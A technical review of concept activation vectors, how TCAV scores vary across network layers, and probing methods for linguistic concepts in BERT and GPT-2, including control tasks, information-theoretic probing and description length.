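The examples without the concept matter as well. *Explaining Explainability* demonstrates this with a ResNet-50 trained to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. The medical concepts are features dermatologists look for, such as streaks or blood vessels, which experts had labelled as regular, irregular or absent. The paper also tests rulers, dark corners and dark borders as possible confounders.

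| Concept | Negative examples | CAV accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Medical features | Random skin images | 50–65% |
| Medical features | Images without the feature | 60–75% |
| Confounders | Random images | 80–90% |

Replacing random negative examples with images lacking the feature made the medical CAVs more accurate, but CAVs with opposite meanings were then often the most similar pair. "Regular vascular structures" had a similarity of 0.11 with "irregular vascular structures" and zero or less with every other concept. This pattern did not appear with random negatives.

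*Explaining Explainability* suggests that the CAVs for opposite concepts are similar because they share a negative set. A classifier trained to separate regular blood vessels from no blood vessels can succeed by detecting blood vessels of any kind, and so can the classifier for irregular ones. To isolate regularity, the researcher would have to train on regular against irregular examples, as in a relative CAV.

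The TCAV scores did not reveal a problem. They were similar with either negative set, many were consistent across layers, and irregular features had high scores for the malignant class, as a dermatologist would expect. The paper nevertheless concludes that neither set of medical CAVs can produce meaningful scores. The classifiers trained with random negatives were barely better than chance, and the CAVs trained with the other negatives probably represent something other than the intended concepts.

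### What a rising curve can mean

Given these results, any rise in CAV accuracy with depth may occur because the concept has become easier to read or because something that accompanies it has. Suppose that 90% of the horse pictures in a test show grass and only 10% of the others do, and that a classifier for "horse" relies entirely on grass. If it detects grass with accuracy *q*, its accuracy for horses is 0.9*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*). When *q* rises from 60% at an early layer to 95% at a late one, better grass detection alone raises the accuracy for "horse" from 58% to 86%.

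Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, show how strongly such correlations can affect probe scores in a fixed network. They trained a network to classify skin lesions using images without microscope artefacts, then added an artificial artefact to some of the images used for testing concepts. They made nine versions of this test set, with correlations between the artefact and melanoma ranging from 0.30 to 0.94. The network was the same each time and could not have learned to rely on the artefact, but the artefact's share of the total probe score over 18 concepts and classes rose with the correlation, to as much as 12%. This is probably because the network represents melanoma, which predicts the artefact in these images. CAV-based scores also stayed high, but did not follow the correlation as steadily.

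Their own method, ICON, considers all the labelled concepts together and calculates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each one explains. By this measure, the artefact explained less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers at every level of correlation. They also compared this network with one trained on images in which 40% of the melanomas had the artefact. Both networks encoded the artefact in their early layers. The first filtered it out over the last few layers, while the second kept a large share of it all the way to the output. Ordinary probes and CAVs showed slight and inconsistent differences between the two networks.

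ICON's curves measure how much of a layer's variation a concept accounts for, while accuracy curves measure how well the concept can be read from the layer. A concept can account for less than 1% of the variation and still be perfectly readable. When two concepts overlap, ICON also assigns the shared variation to whichever contributes more, which Rane and colleagues describe as a convention chosen to reduce false alarms. A low score may therefore mean that a concept is absent or that its shared variation was assigned to a stronger one.

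It is unknown how much of the rise in published curves is due to correlated features. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect that later layers may give higher accuracy but worse alignment, and they call for more research on this. They measured alignment at only one layer, so their scores cannot show a trend across layers. Plotting hard accuracy next to ordinary accuracy at every layer would help answer this question. If only ordinary accuracy rose, the background would be the likely cause. Language model researchers have developed other checks, including control tasks and description length.

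### What the remedies repair

The most direct remedy is to use better negative examples. For "horse", these would include empty pastures and cows on grass, so that grass no longer separates the two sets. The false positives described earlier can serve as negative examples if the researcher labels them correctly. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recommend this kind of training but did not test it. The study of high-low frequency boundaries did something similar by training probes to distinguish those boundaries from ordinary edges. This remedy requires images in which the concept and its correlate occur separately, and the third version of Elements has none.

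In tests, ordinary classifiers kept improving as the number of images per set rose from 10 to 250, while the difference of means hardly changed. If 99 of 100 horses stand on grass, a classifier can adjust its boundary to fit the exception, but the exception barely changes an average. This limits the case for the difference of means, which did well when Pahde and colleagues inserted or changed the concept themselves. On ordinary photographs, its direction also includes whatever regularly accompanies the concept, which probably explains its low hard accuracy.

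Pooling each channel over the grid removes cues that depend on position. Many CAVs for "building" relied on the upper corners of the image, possibly because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. Pooling made this much less common and raised accuracy, hard accuracy and the segmentation score by about two percentage points each. The correlation between horses and grass remains, however, because a channel that responds to grass still does so after pooling.

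Outlines of the objects reduce reliance on the background more effectively. CAVs trained on them had the best hard accuracy but the worst ordinary accuracy. They also tended to respond more strongly to textures, such as shiny metal for "car", than to parts such as wheels. Someone has to outline the objects, which is impossible for a concept without a location, such as "black-and-white photograph".

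When the correlated concepts have labels of their own, researchers can separate their CAVs afterwards. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025), Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues train all the CAVs together and penalize any pair that is not perpendicular. On photographs of celebrities with 40 labelled attributes, the CAVs became almost perfectly perpendicular, and on average they separated images with and without each attribute nearly as well as before. Separation improved for some attributes and worsened for others, most of all for "young". When the researchers moved an image generator's activations along the original CAV for "necktie", faces gained moustaches and glasses as well as a tie, but moving them along the adjusted CAV mostly added just the tie.

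They also tested the method on a network that had learned to associate a timestamp with blond hair, using images in which a white box often accompanied the timestamp. Removing the original timestamp direction from the activations sharply reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs. When the adjusted direction was removed instead, the network did well on photographs with and without a timestamp. This result is better evidence for the method than the angles between the CAVs, because the CAVs could be perpendicular and still all be wrong. The true directions of some concepts, such as "beard" and "moustache", may also not be perpendicular, and for these the penalty could make a correct CAV worse.

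## Why TCAV scores differ between layers

A concept's TCAV score can change from one layer to the next, so even a CAV that captures the right concept is not enough to determine how the concept influences the output. Kim and colleagues plotted scores for all layers of GoogLeNet, an older image classifier, and for the last three of Inception v3. For the class "zebra", the texture "striped" was already influential in early layers. For "ping-pong ball", the influence of a concept representing a particular race grew stronger towards the output. They regard scores near the output as evidence of more direct influence, presumably because few layers remain to alter the effect.

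The contrast comes from only two classes and the scores are relative, so it doesn't establish that textures generally matter early and social categories late. *Explaining Explainability* reports the opposite pattern for stripes in a ResNet-50. The classes "tiger" and "leopard" seemed insensitive to "striped" at the earlier layers tested, and a positive influence appeared only at the second-to-last of the network's 16 blocks. The CAVs were more than 96% accurate at every layer tested, so the change in influence did not come from stripes becoming detectable.

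The paper found a contradiction between layers in a small network trained on the artificial Elements images. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next. The negative influence is more plausible, because each image contains four shapes and a cross takes a place that a red square could have had. CAVs for shapes were more than 93% accurate at every layer tested, so accuracy did not reveal the problem at the earlier layer.

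### When two CAVs represent the same change

*Explaining Explainability* defines what it would take for CAVs at two layers to mean the same thing to the network. Let *a* be the activations at the earlier layer, *f* the part of the network between the two layers, *v* the earlier CAV and *v*′ the later one. The CAVs are consistent if, for every input,

*f*(*a* + *v*) = *f*(*a*) + *v*′

In other words, taking a step along *v* and then running the layers in between must give the same result as running those layers and then taking a step along *v*′. The paper proves that, for a smooth *f*, such a pair exists only if

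*f*(*a*) = *p*(*a*) + *Ma* + *c*

where *M* is a matrix, *c* is a constant vector and *p* is periodic, meaning that it returns to the same value after every step of *v*. The linear part must also change along *v*, because otherwise *v*′ would be zero.

Let *M* be any matrix that turns *v* into *v*′, and let *p*(*a*) be what remains of *f*(*a*) after subtracting *Ma*. A step of *v* changes both *f*(*a*) and *Ma* by *v*′, so *p*(*a*) stays the same, which makes *p* periodic along *v*. The condition applies only to steps along *v*, and a function that does not vary in that direction also counts as periodic, so *f* can be highly non-linear in other directions. However, the same step along *v* must change *f*(*a*) by the same amount in every image.

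Ordinary networks respond differently to the same step depending on the image. Suppose the step raises one activation by 0.5 and the next operation is a ReLU. The output rises by 0.5 for an image where the activation is 2 but stays at zero for one where it is −1, so no fixed *v*′ can match both. Most neurons have positive activations for some images and negative activations for others, so exact consistency across a ReLU is very unlikely.

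The experiments measured the consistency error of real CAVs, which is the distance between the two sides of the first equation. They used small steps, typically 1% of the average length of the activation vectors. For "striped" in a late layer of ResNet-50, ordinary CAVs had a smaller error than random directions or CAVs trained on random images. Adjusting *v*′ directly reduced the error much further, but not to zero. CAVs at different layers are therefore related but do not represent the same change.

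### How inconsistent CAVs produce different scores

TCAV scores can agree even when CAVs are not exactly consistent, because the score uses only the sign of each sensitivity. The chain rule of calculus shows when they differ. Let *J* be the matrix of slopes of *f* at a particular image, so that *Jv* is the change at the later layer caused by a small step along *v*. Then

sensitivity at the earlier layer = (gradient at the later layer) · *Jv*

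sensitivity at the later layer = (gradient at the later layer) · *v*′

Both scores use the same gradient, provided that no connection bypasses the later layer. Any difference between them must then come from the difference between *Jv* and *v*′. The scores measure the network's response to two different changes, so a difference between them does not mean that the network has become more or less sensitive to one fixed change on the way to the output.

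In a toy network, TCAV can give opposite scores at two layers even though the concept is perfectly readable at both. The earlier layer has a single activation *a*, which is 0 for plain images and 3 for striped ones, including zebras. The later layer computes *b*₁ = ReLU(*a*) and *b*₂ = ReLU(*a* − 2), so plain images are at (0, 0) and striped ones at (3, 1). The zebra logit is *b*₁ − 2*b*₂, which is 0 for plain images and 1 for striped ones.

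At the earlier layer, the CAV points towards larger values of *a*. For a zebra image, increasing *a* slightly raises *b*₁ and *b*₂ equally, which lowers the logit, so the TCAV score is 0. At the later layer, the CAV points from (0, 0) to (3, 1). A small step along it raises *b*₁ three times as much as *b*₂, which raises the logit, so the score is 1. Both scores are correct. The earlier one measures the effect of making an already striped image slightly stripier, while the later one measures the effect of moving in the overall direction from plain to striped images.

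### How often layers disagree

To measure disagreement, *Explaining Explainability* counts how many layers have a TCAV score above the "null", which is the average score of CAVs trained on random images and is usually close to 0.5:

layer consistency = |2 × (share of layers above the null − 0.5)|

With eight layers, consistency is 1 if all are on the same side, 0.5 if they split six to two, and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.841 over 690 combinations of concept and class in Elements, and 0.868 over 96 combinations in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Consistency was 0.5 or lower in 23% of the Elements cases and 14% of the ImageNet cases. The layers split evenly in 5.5% of the Elements cases and 2.1% of the ImageNet cases.

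If each of eight layers fell on either side at random, the average would be about 0.27, so complete disagreement is the exception. However, some agreement is expected because neighbouring layers share most of their computation. The ResNet-50 figures cover only eight late layers, and the paper focused on layers where CAVs were at least 90% accurate, so consistency across a whole network could be lower.

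CAV accuracy does not help in deciding which layer's TCAV score to trust. In the paper's melanoma classifier, the concept "ruler" had a positive influence on the malignant class at one layer and a negative influence at a later one, although the two sets of CAVs differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point. The paper draws no conclusion about whether rulers affect the diagnosis.

Some differences between layers are probably noise, because the signs of near-zero sensitivities depend on which random images the researcher drew. Schnoor and colleagues warn that this instability can reverse the conclusions of comparisons between layers. The amount of noise also differs between layers, so using the same number of images in each does not make the scores equally reliable. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the choice of layer affects how much CAVs vary for a given number of examples, and they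 advise researchers to reconsider that number for each new layer.

### Scores before a linear output step

At the penultimate layer, only a linear step remains, and the score takes an extreme form. If *w* is the weight vector for a class, its logit is *w* · *a* + *b*. The gradient is *w* for every image, so the sensitivity to a CAV *v* is always *w* · *v*. Either every image in the class has a positive sensitivity or none does:

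TCAV score = 1 if *w* · *v* > 0, and 0 otherwise

Suppose *w* has length 2. A CAV that points in the same direction as *w* gives a sensitivity of 2, while one at 89.4 degrees to *w* gives 0.02. Both get a TCAV score of 1, although the logit responds a hundred times more strongly to the first CAV. Rotating the second CAV just over one degree further from *w* would change its sensitivity to −0.02 and its score to 0. The smooth score from *α-TCAV* can separate the two cases when the CAVs are noisy. If the sensitivity varied between CAVs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the smooth scores would be 1.00 and 0.58.

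Published scores for such a layer can still lie between 0 and 1, because researchers average the scores of CAVs trained with different random images. The average is then the fraction of CAVs that gave a positive sign, not the fraction of images that did. For example, Aslam and colleagues report an average score of 0.533 for "necktie" at the last convolutional block of Inception v3, with a standard deviation of 0.507. With 30 CAVs, 16 scores of 1 and 14 scores of 0 would give these figures.

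*Explaining Explainability* left such layers out of its main experiments because TCAV relies on sensitivities that vary between images. Aslam and colleagues instead take advantage of this simplicity. Their method, E-TCAV, uses the sign of *w* · *v* at the penultimate layer to estimate the TCAV score for any of the network's last five layers, without running the class's images through the network. In tests on photographs of faces, this reduced computing time by 13% to 32%.

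### How well the penultimate layer represents its neighbours

The estimate is useful only if the other layers would have given similar scores. Aslam and colleagues test this by choosing a threshold and asking whether two layers' scores fall on the same side of it, then averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Scores of 0.9 and 0.6 disagree only for thresholds between those values, so their agreement is 0.7. In general,

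agreement = 1 − average absolute difference between the two layers' TCAV scores

where the average is over concepts. If the penultimate score is 0 or 1 and the other layer's score is a neutral 0.5, the agreement is 0.5. Values well below that mean that the two layers tend to give opposite answers.

The table shows the agreement between the penultimate layer of ResNet-50 and the five blocks before it. The CAVs are differences of means except in the last column.

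| Block | Faces | Skin lesions | Artificial shapes | ImageNet | ImageNet, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (last) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.955 | 1.000 | 0.950 |
| 15 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.906 | 0.662 | 0.932 |
| 14 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.804 | 0.631 | 0.795 |
| 13 | 1.000 | 0.903 | 0.783 | 0.352 | 0.540 |
| 12 | 1.000 | 0.885 | 0.650 | 0.244 | 0.443 |

Across Inception v3, DenseNet-121 and this network, agreement was above 0.75 in 45 of 60 cases with the difference of means and in 35 of 60 with an SVM. The gap between the two methods was largest in RoBERTa, a language model that the researchers trained to detect toxic comments. Agreement was 1.000 at all five layers with the difference of means, but between 0.440 and 0.697 with an SVM. RoBERTa's standard output stage contains a non-linear step, so the researchers used a layer after that step as the penultimate one.

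The perfect scores are less impressive given the concepts and classes tested. The RoBERTa test used three concepts, "insult", "obscene" and "neutral", which nearly restate the distinction between toxic and harmless comments. Many of the face concepts, such as "mustache" and "wearing lipstick", were also good clues to the class, which in most of those tests was the person's gender. The ImageNet test had only one concept, stripes, and four animal classes.

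Some of the agreement is also mathematically guaranteed. In ResNet-50, the only step between the last block and the penultimate layer is averaging each channel over the grid. Averaging is linear, so averaging the difference of means before this step gives the difference of means after it. The two layers must therefore give the same score if the example images are the same. We learn almost nothing about the network from the first row of the table, and the small shortfall for artificial shapes probably comes from different random examples.

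An SVM does not have this property, because it fits a new boundary at each layer. In Inception v3, too, the only step between the last block and the penultimate layer is averaging, yet with an SVM their agreement on faces was 0.420. Nothing in the network can explain that disagreement, so it must come from how the CAVs were fitted. This is the best evidence for Aslam and colleagues' claim that the choice of classifier causes much of the variation between layers.

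The method used to compute the CAV does not explain all of the variation. On ImageNet, the SVM agreed better than the difference of means at 9 of the 15 layers, and Aslam and colleagues recommend the SVM for such complex tasks. With the difference of means, agreement was 0.237 at one late block of Inception v3 on artificial shapes. In DenseNet-121 on faces, it was 0.999 at the second-to-last layer measured but 0.200 at the last. DenseNet's design may explain this drop. Each of its layers adds a small set of new channels to those already computed, so measuring one layer's output probably leaves out most of what the classifier receives. These exceptions occur at layers where E-TCAV recommends the penultimate score, and a researcher who computed only that score would not notice them.

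### Merging the CAVs of all layers

Another approach is to adjust the CAVs until their scores agree. He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, argue that variation between layers makes it unclear which layer to interpret. They combine the CAVs for a concept into one "global" CAV in four steps:

1. For each layer, train an autoencoder to compress the layer's CAVs to a fixed length, such as 4,096 numbers, and then restore their original directions.
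2. Train another network to make the compressed CAVs for one concept similar across layers, while keeping them different from CAVs trained on random images.
3. Combine the adjusted CAVs using attention, which learns how to weight the layers, and average the result.
4. Use each layer's autoencoder to turn the global CAV back into a CAV for that layer, and compute TCAV scores as usual.

The training in the third step minimises the variance of the TCAV scores across layers plus a penalty for CAVs that move away from their earlier directions. The variance has three times the weight of the penalty. Minimising the variance alone could produce any CAVs with equal scores, including meaningless ones that score 0.5 in every layer. When the researchers removed the penalties that preserve the original directions, the scores did converge to about 0.5.

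The method made scores more uniform in all 27 combinations of network, class and concept that He and colleagues report. The results for zebras in GoogLeNet are typical of the larger changes:

| Concept | Mean score before | Mean score after | Standard deviation across layers before | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dotted | 0.463 | 0.373 | 0.218 | 0.019 |
| Striped | 0.783 | 0.699 | 0.185 | 0.042 |
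| Zigzagged | 0.647 | 0.503 | 0.232 | 0.027 |

The smaller spread is weak evidence that the method has found the true concept, because the training minimises the spread. The scores are not always more sensible after merging. In ResNet50V2, a variant of ResNet-50, "striped" and "zigzagged" both score 0.597 for zebras. In MobileNetV2, a smaller network, "zigzagged" scores 0.628 and "striped" scores 0.600, much as they did before merging.

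Two other tests are more informative, because the training did not optimise for their outcomes. In heat maps of where a concept appears in an image, the merged CAV for "striped" put more weight on the zebra's body and less on the sky, though the paper shows only a few such examples. He and colleagues also attacked TCAV by altering the example images for "dotted" so that their activations at one layer of GoogLeNet resembled those for "striped". This raised the ordinary TCAV score at that layer from 0.52 to 0.96, but the merged score only from 0.38 to 0.49. Averaged over all layers, the merged score rose from 0.37 to 0.53, so merging reduced the effect of the attack without preventing it.

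### One concept or several?

Researchers are justified in removing disagreement between layers when it comes from the measurement. If the only operation between two layers is averaging, and CAVs trained with an SVM give them different TCAV scores, the researcher can safely discard the difference. Researchers can also discard scores that change with each new draw of random images. Kim and colleagues' significance test already removes some of these without altering the CAVs.

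CAVs with the same label may also capture different parts of a concept at different layers. *Explaining Explainability* generated images that strongly activate the "car" CAVs at successive layers of ResNet-50. The images contained box-like shapes at earlier layers and recognisable sections of cars at later ones. This evidence is only qualitative, but it suggests that an early score for "car" partly measures the influence of boxes. A network could respond positively to boxes and negatively to whole cars, or the reverse, and averaging the scores across layers would hide both effects.

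Equal TCAV scores at two layers don't show that the same images have positive sensitivity at both. Suppose both layers score 0.6 for a class of 100 zebra photographs. The 60 photographs with positive sensitivity could be the same at both layers, or the two groups could have as few as 20 in common. GCAV's variance term has the same value in either case. It also doesn't measure whether a step along one layer's CAV produces the corresponding step at the next layer, as the definition of layer consistency requires.

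A better test of merging would use a network where a concept's influence is known to reverse between layers, as in the toy example. A method that removes only noise should preserve the reversal, but one trained to equalise the scores might erase it. For ordinary networks, researchers could take a small step along the earlier CAV, pass it through the intermediate layers, and compare the resulting change with a step along the later CAV for each image. If the two changes are similar and the scores still differ, the likely cause is noise or a near-zero sensitivity. If the changes are very different, the scores measure the effects of different changes, and a single score would have to omit one of them. *Explaining Explainability* recommends computing CAVs at several layers, which at least makes such differences visible.

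## Linguistic concepts measured by probing

Researchers have studied the layers of language models largely by training probes for grammatical concepts. Like CAV accuracy, the accuracy of these probes measures only how well a concept can be read from a layer's activations.

Part of speech is the usual example of a linguistic concept measured by probing. A researcher takes a text in which every word has a label such as noun or verb and trains a probe at each layer to predict the label from the token's vector. This probe distinguishes among many labels, unlike the binary classifier behind a CAV.

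For most words, the part-of-speech label hardly depends on context. "The" is nearly always an article, though "love" can be a noun or a verb. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) found in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that probes assigned 89% of the labels correctly at layer 0, where a token has the same vector in every sentence. Later layers can therefore add at most 11 percentage points, so a nearly flat curve of accuracy by layer may still include most of what context contributes.

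### The pipeline claim

BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, learns mainly by filling in hidden words, so each token's vector can draw on the words on both sides. Older language software worked as a pipeline that assigned parts of speech first, then worked out the grammatical structure, and then the meaning. Tenney and colleagues tested whether BERT's layers follow the same order.

They trained probes for eight tasks. Besides part of speech, these included constituents (which words form a phrase), dependencies (which word depends on which), entities (whether a name refers to a person, a place or an organisation), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing). Each probe received only the vectors of the words it had to label, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT.

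The probes did not use one layer at a time. For each task, a probe worked on a weighted average of a token's vectors at all layers:

vector = γ (*s*₀*h*₀ + *s*₁*h*₁ + … + *s*_L*h*_L)

Here *h*₀ to *h*_L are the vectors at layers 0 to L, γ is a scaling factor, and the weights *s* are positive and add up to 1. The probe learns γ and the weights. The "centre of gravity" is the average of the layer numbers, weighted by *s*. For example, weights of 0.2 on layer 2 and 0.8 on layer 7 give a centre of gravity of 6.

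For another measure, the "expected layer", Tenney and colleagues trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. If Δ_ℓ is the improvement in score from adding layer ℓ, then

expected layer = Σ ℓ Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ

with both sums starting at layer 1. Suppose a four-layer model scores 89% at layer 0 and then 95%, 96%, 97% and 97% as the layers are added. The improvements are 6, 1, 1 and 0 points, and the expected layer is (6 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 1 × 3) / 8, or about 1.4. The 89% plays no part in it.

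An expected layer of 1.4 describes where the concept becomes readable, but this measure cannot detect a later decline. If layers 3 and 4 in the example contained no trace of part of speech, the later probes could still read it from layers 1 and 2. Tenney and colleagues had a good reason to include the earlier layers, since information may be spread over several layers and BERT may discard some of it higher up.

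The expected layer also depends on the mix of test examples. If easy cases become readable at layer 1 and hard ones at layer 5, the expected layer is 2 for a test set with three easy cases for every hard one. Reversing that ratio raises it to 4, although the network is the same.

By both measures, part of speech came earliest in BERT's layers, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. This order was generally the same in the 12-layer and 24-layer versions. Information about syntax was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was more spread out. The weights were almost uniform across layers for two tasks, one on relations between words and the other on properties of the participants in an event.

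The two measures gave the same order but different depths. In the 24-layer version, most of the improvement in score came in layers 1 to 7, whereas the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts, since simple statistics are enough for many examples and the hard ones take more layers. The difference is clearest for entities. The probes could label many of them by layer 1, which gives a low expected layer, but the score kept improving in the higher layers, and the weights were slightly higher there.

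Individual sentences can also depart from the order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a place. They changed the label to an organisation (the sports team) only after the probe for semantic roles had identified Toronto as the one getting "smoked", so the semantic role was identified before the type of name was settled.

### Is the order real?

Niu and colleagues challenged the pipeline in 2022. According to *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026), they showed that the reported layer effects may be artefacts of position and training dynamics. Training dynamics seem especially likely to affect the centre of gravity. Neighbouring layers of a transformer contain similar vectors, so a probe might do almost equally well with its weight on layer 10 or layer 13, and chance events in training could determine which layer receives it. The 2026 paper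 also cites evidence that grammatical features in GPT-2 are distributed throughout the layers and vary with the complexity of the sentence.

*Derivational Probing* (2025) tests the order within syntax. It uses a "structural probe", which learns a matrix *B* so that the distance between two words' vectors,

*d*(*i*, *j*) = ‖*Bhᵢ* − *Bhⱼ*‖

matches the number of steps between the words in the sentence's dependency tree. Linking the words by the shortest distances then gives a predicted tree, and the score is the share of correct links. The paper computes an expected layer separately for links inside phrases and for links between the main verb and the words that depend directly on it. In "The concert caused a major stir", the link from "stir" to "major" belongs to a phrase, while those from "caused" to "concert" and "stir" form the overall structure of the clause.

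On 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia, phrases had a lower expected layer than clause structure in both sizes of BERT. In GPT-2, the two expected layers were nearly equal. GPT-2 is a decoder, a model that predicts the next token and computes each vector from only the tokens so far. So not all language models build phrases before clauses, though the comparison covers just two families of models.

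*Derivational Probing* found that scores for whole sentences levelled off around the middle layers of BERT and did not fall afterwards. Earlier studies with structural probes had found that scores peaked in the middle layers and then declined. The paper attributes the difference to its use of cumulative averages, which always include the earlier layers. The same concept in the same model can therefore appear to fade or persist, depending on whether the probe uses one layer or all layers up to that point.

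The paper also links grammatical errors to the layer at which clause structure appears. It compared the probability that BERT assigned to sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" with the probability for the same sentences with the wrong verb form, here "avoids". When BERT gave the wrong form a higher probability, clause structure tended to appear too early in the 12-layer model and too late in the 24-layer model. The paper infers that an intermediate depth is optimal. However, this inference is based on only 16 errors by the 12-layer model and 17 by the 24-layer model, out of 1,000 examples each.

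### The middle layers in a review of 337 articles

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models, published up to July 2025. Of these, 56 probing studies report where in the model they read syntactic information best, most often the middle layers. Most of these studies describe the encoding as stronger in those layers but not exclusive to them. The reviewers found the line between "middle" and "upper" layers somewhat subjective, since studies draw it in different places.

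This result is compatible with a rough order from part of speech to coreference, because the count combines many kinds of syntax, but it is less compatible with a strict pipeline. Graichen and colleagues prefer to describe the layers as a gradual transformation with overlapping stages.

Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% recovered syntactic information from the model, though the reviewers note that publication bias may have raised this figure. It is evidently much easier for a probe to recover syntactic information than for a model to get the grammar right. The share of successful studies hardly varied between kinds of syntax, but the models' own accuracy did. In a widely used English test, models choose between a correct sentence and a slightly altered, incorrect one. Their median accuracy was above 85% for every kind of agreement, such as that between subject and verb, but below 75% for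 several phenomena that also involve meaning, such as which noun a pronoun can refer to.

The evidence also comes mostly from BERT-based models and from English. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results in the review, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. English was the only language tested in 69% of the articles.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe with enough weights and training data can learn labels that have nothing to do with grammar, so high accuracy might reflect the probe's own capacity. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this capacity with a control task. They draw a random label for each word in the vocabulary and give it to every occurrence of that word. "Dog" might always count as a preposition and "quickly" as a noun. The labels follow no linguistic rule, so the probe has to memorise them word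 by word. The difference between the two results is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Barez and colleagues explain that if selectivity is low, researchers cannot tell whether the probe has used the intended property or something spurious. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for part of speech were about as accurate as small neural networks and more selective, which supports keeping probes simple.

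Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The language model ELMo has two layers that take context into account, and probes for part of speech were slightly more accurate on the first but more selective on the second. Whether the concept seems to become easier or harder to read with depth therefore depends on the measure used.

The reversal may have more to do with word identity than with part of speech. A probe must recognise individual words to solve the control task, and this is probably easier in a layer closer to the input. If accuracy between two layers falls from 97% to 96% on the real task and from 75% to 65% on the control task, selectivity rises from 22 to 31 points, although part of speech has become no easier to predict. Higher selectivity makes it less likely that the probe has simply memorised a list of words, but it does not show that the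 layer contains more grammatical information.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) objects to the control task. In real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best strategy for the control task is therefore to memorise a label for each known word and guess the most frequent label for the rest, which is quite unlike tagging real language.

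*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn the random labels. Its method prompts the model for labels instead of using a separate classifier. It reached 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. By that measure it was the least selective method compared, although the paper's other tests suggested it was the most selective. The paper concludes that the representations may help with the control task, in which case high control accuracy does not prove that the probe learned the labels on its own.

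Researchers still use control tasks, and recent ones test whether probes rely on a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which of a model's internal states from its written-out reasoning would help it reach the right answer. Earlier states helped more often than later ones, so a probe could succeed by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers studied beat this control, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A similar control for part of speech could shuffle labels among occurrences of the same word to test whether a probe relies only on the word's identity.

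### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel and colleagues have a more basic objection to preferring weak probes. By the data processing inequality, BERT's vectors cannot contain more information about parts of speech than the sentence itself does. They therefore consider it uninteresting to ask whether BERT "has" this information, and argue that the most powerful probe gives the best estimate of how much the vectors contain.

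They propose comparing a representation *R* with a simplified version of it, *c*(*R*), which a "control function" produces. For example, *c* could replace each vector in context with a fixed vector for the word. For labels *Y*, the gain is

gain = *I*(*Y*; *R*) − *I*(*Y*; *c*(*R*))

and shows how much information about the labels the simplification removes. With this choice of *c*, it measures the contribution of context.

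The objection is right about mutual information, but most people who plot probe accuracy by layer want to know how easily a concept can be read. That is a question about usable information, which is defined by what a limited probe can extract.

### Description length

Accuracy also doesn't measure how hard it is for a probe to learn the labels. Probes on two layers may both reach 97% accuracy, one after a hundred training examples and the other after a hundred thousand. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure the number of bits needed to transmit all the labels to someone who already has the activations. This number is small if a simple rule links the activations to the labels, and large if the rule is complicated or takes many examples to learn.

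One way to compute it, called online coding, works in steps:

1. Divide the labelled examples into blocks, and send the first block's labels without any probe. With *K* possible labels, each costs log₂ *K* bits.
2. Train a probe on the blocks already sent.
3. Use it to predict the next block. Each label costs −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no blocks are left, and add up the bits.

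In an invented example, 1,000 words each have one of 16 possible labels, and the labels are sent in blocks of 100, 300 and 600. The first block takes 4 bits per label, or 400 bits, at any layer. At layer A, the probe encodes the second block at 1 bit per label and the third at 0.2, for a total of 400 + 300 + 120 = 820 bits. At layer B, it encodes them at 2.5 and 0.2 bits per label, for a total of 400 + 750 + 120 = 1,270 bits. The final probes are equally good, but the concept is easier to learn from layer A.

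Voita and Titov also use a variational code, which counts the bits for the probe's weights as well as those for the labels. They tested their approach on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech data and control task. To make the test hard, they chose a neural network probe with settings that had shown low selectivity. Hewitt and Liang had to tune such probes to make them selective, but description length needed no such tuning. A probe that memorises random labels may end up accurate, but its description length still includes the bits for every label that it could not predict beforehand.

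### What a layer adds to the word itself

Word identity accounts for most of the accuracy on part of speech, so it can also hide what happens to the rest. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, separate the two. The simplest correction is to subtract a baseline, such as the usable information in the word's fixed vector *B*, from that in the layer's vector *R*:

baselined result = *I*ᵥ(*R* → *Y*) − *I*ᵥ(*B* → *Y*)

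Conditional probing instead measures what *R* adds for a probe that already has *B*:

conditional result = *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *B*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *B*, *R*)

In practice, the researcher trains one probe on *B* followed by zeros and another on *B* followed by *R*, then compares their average surprise. Both probes receive the word's fixed vector, so the comparison doesn't count information that *R* only repeats from that vector.

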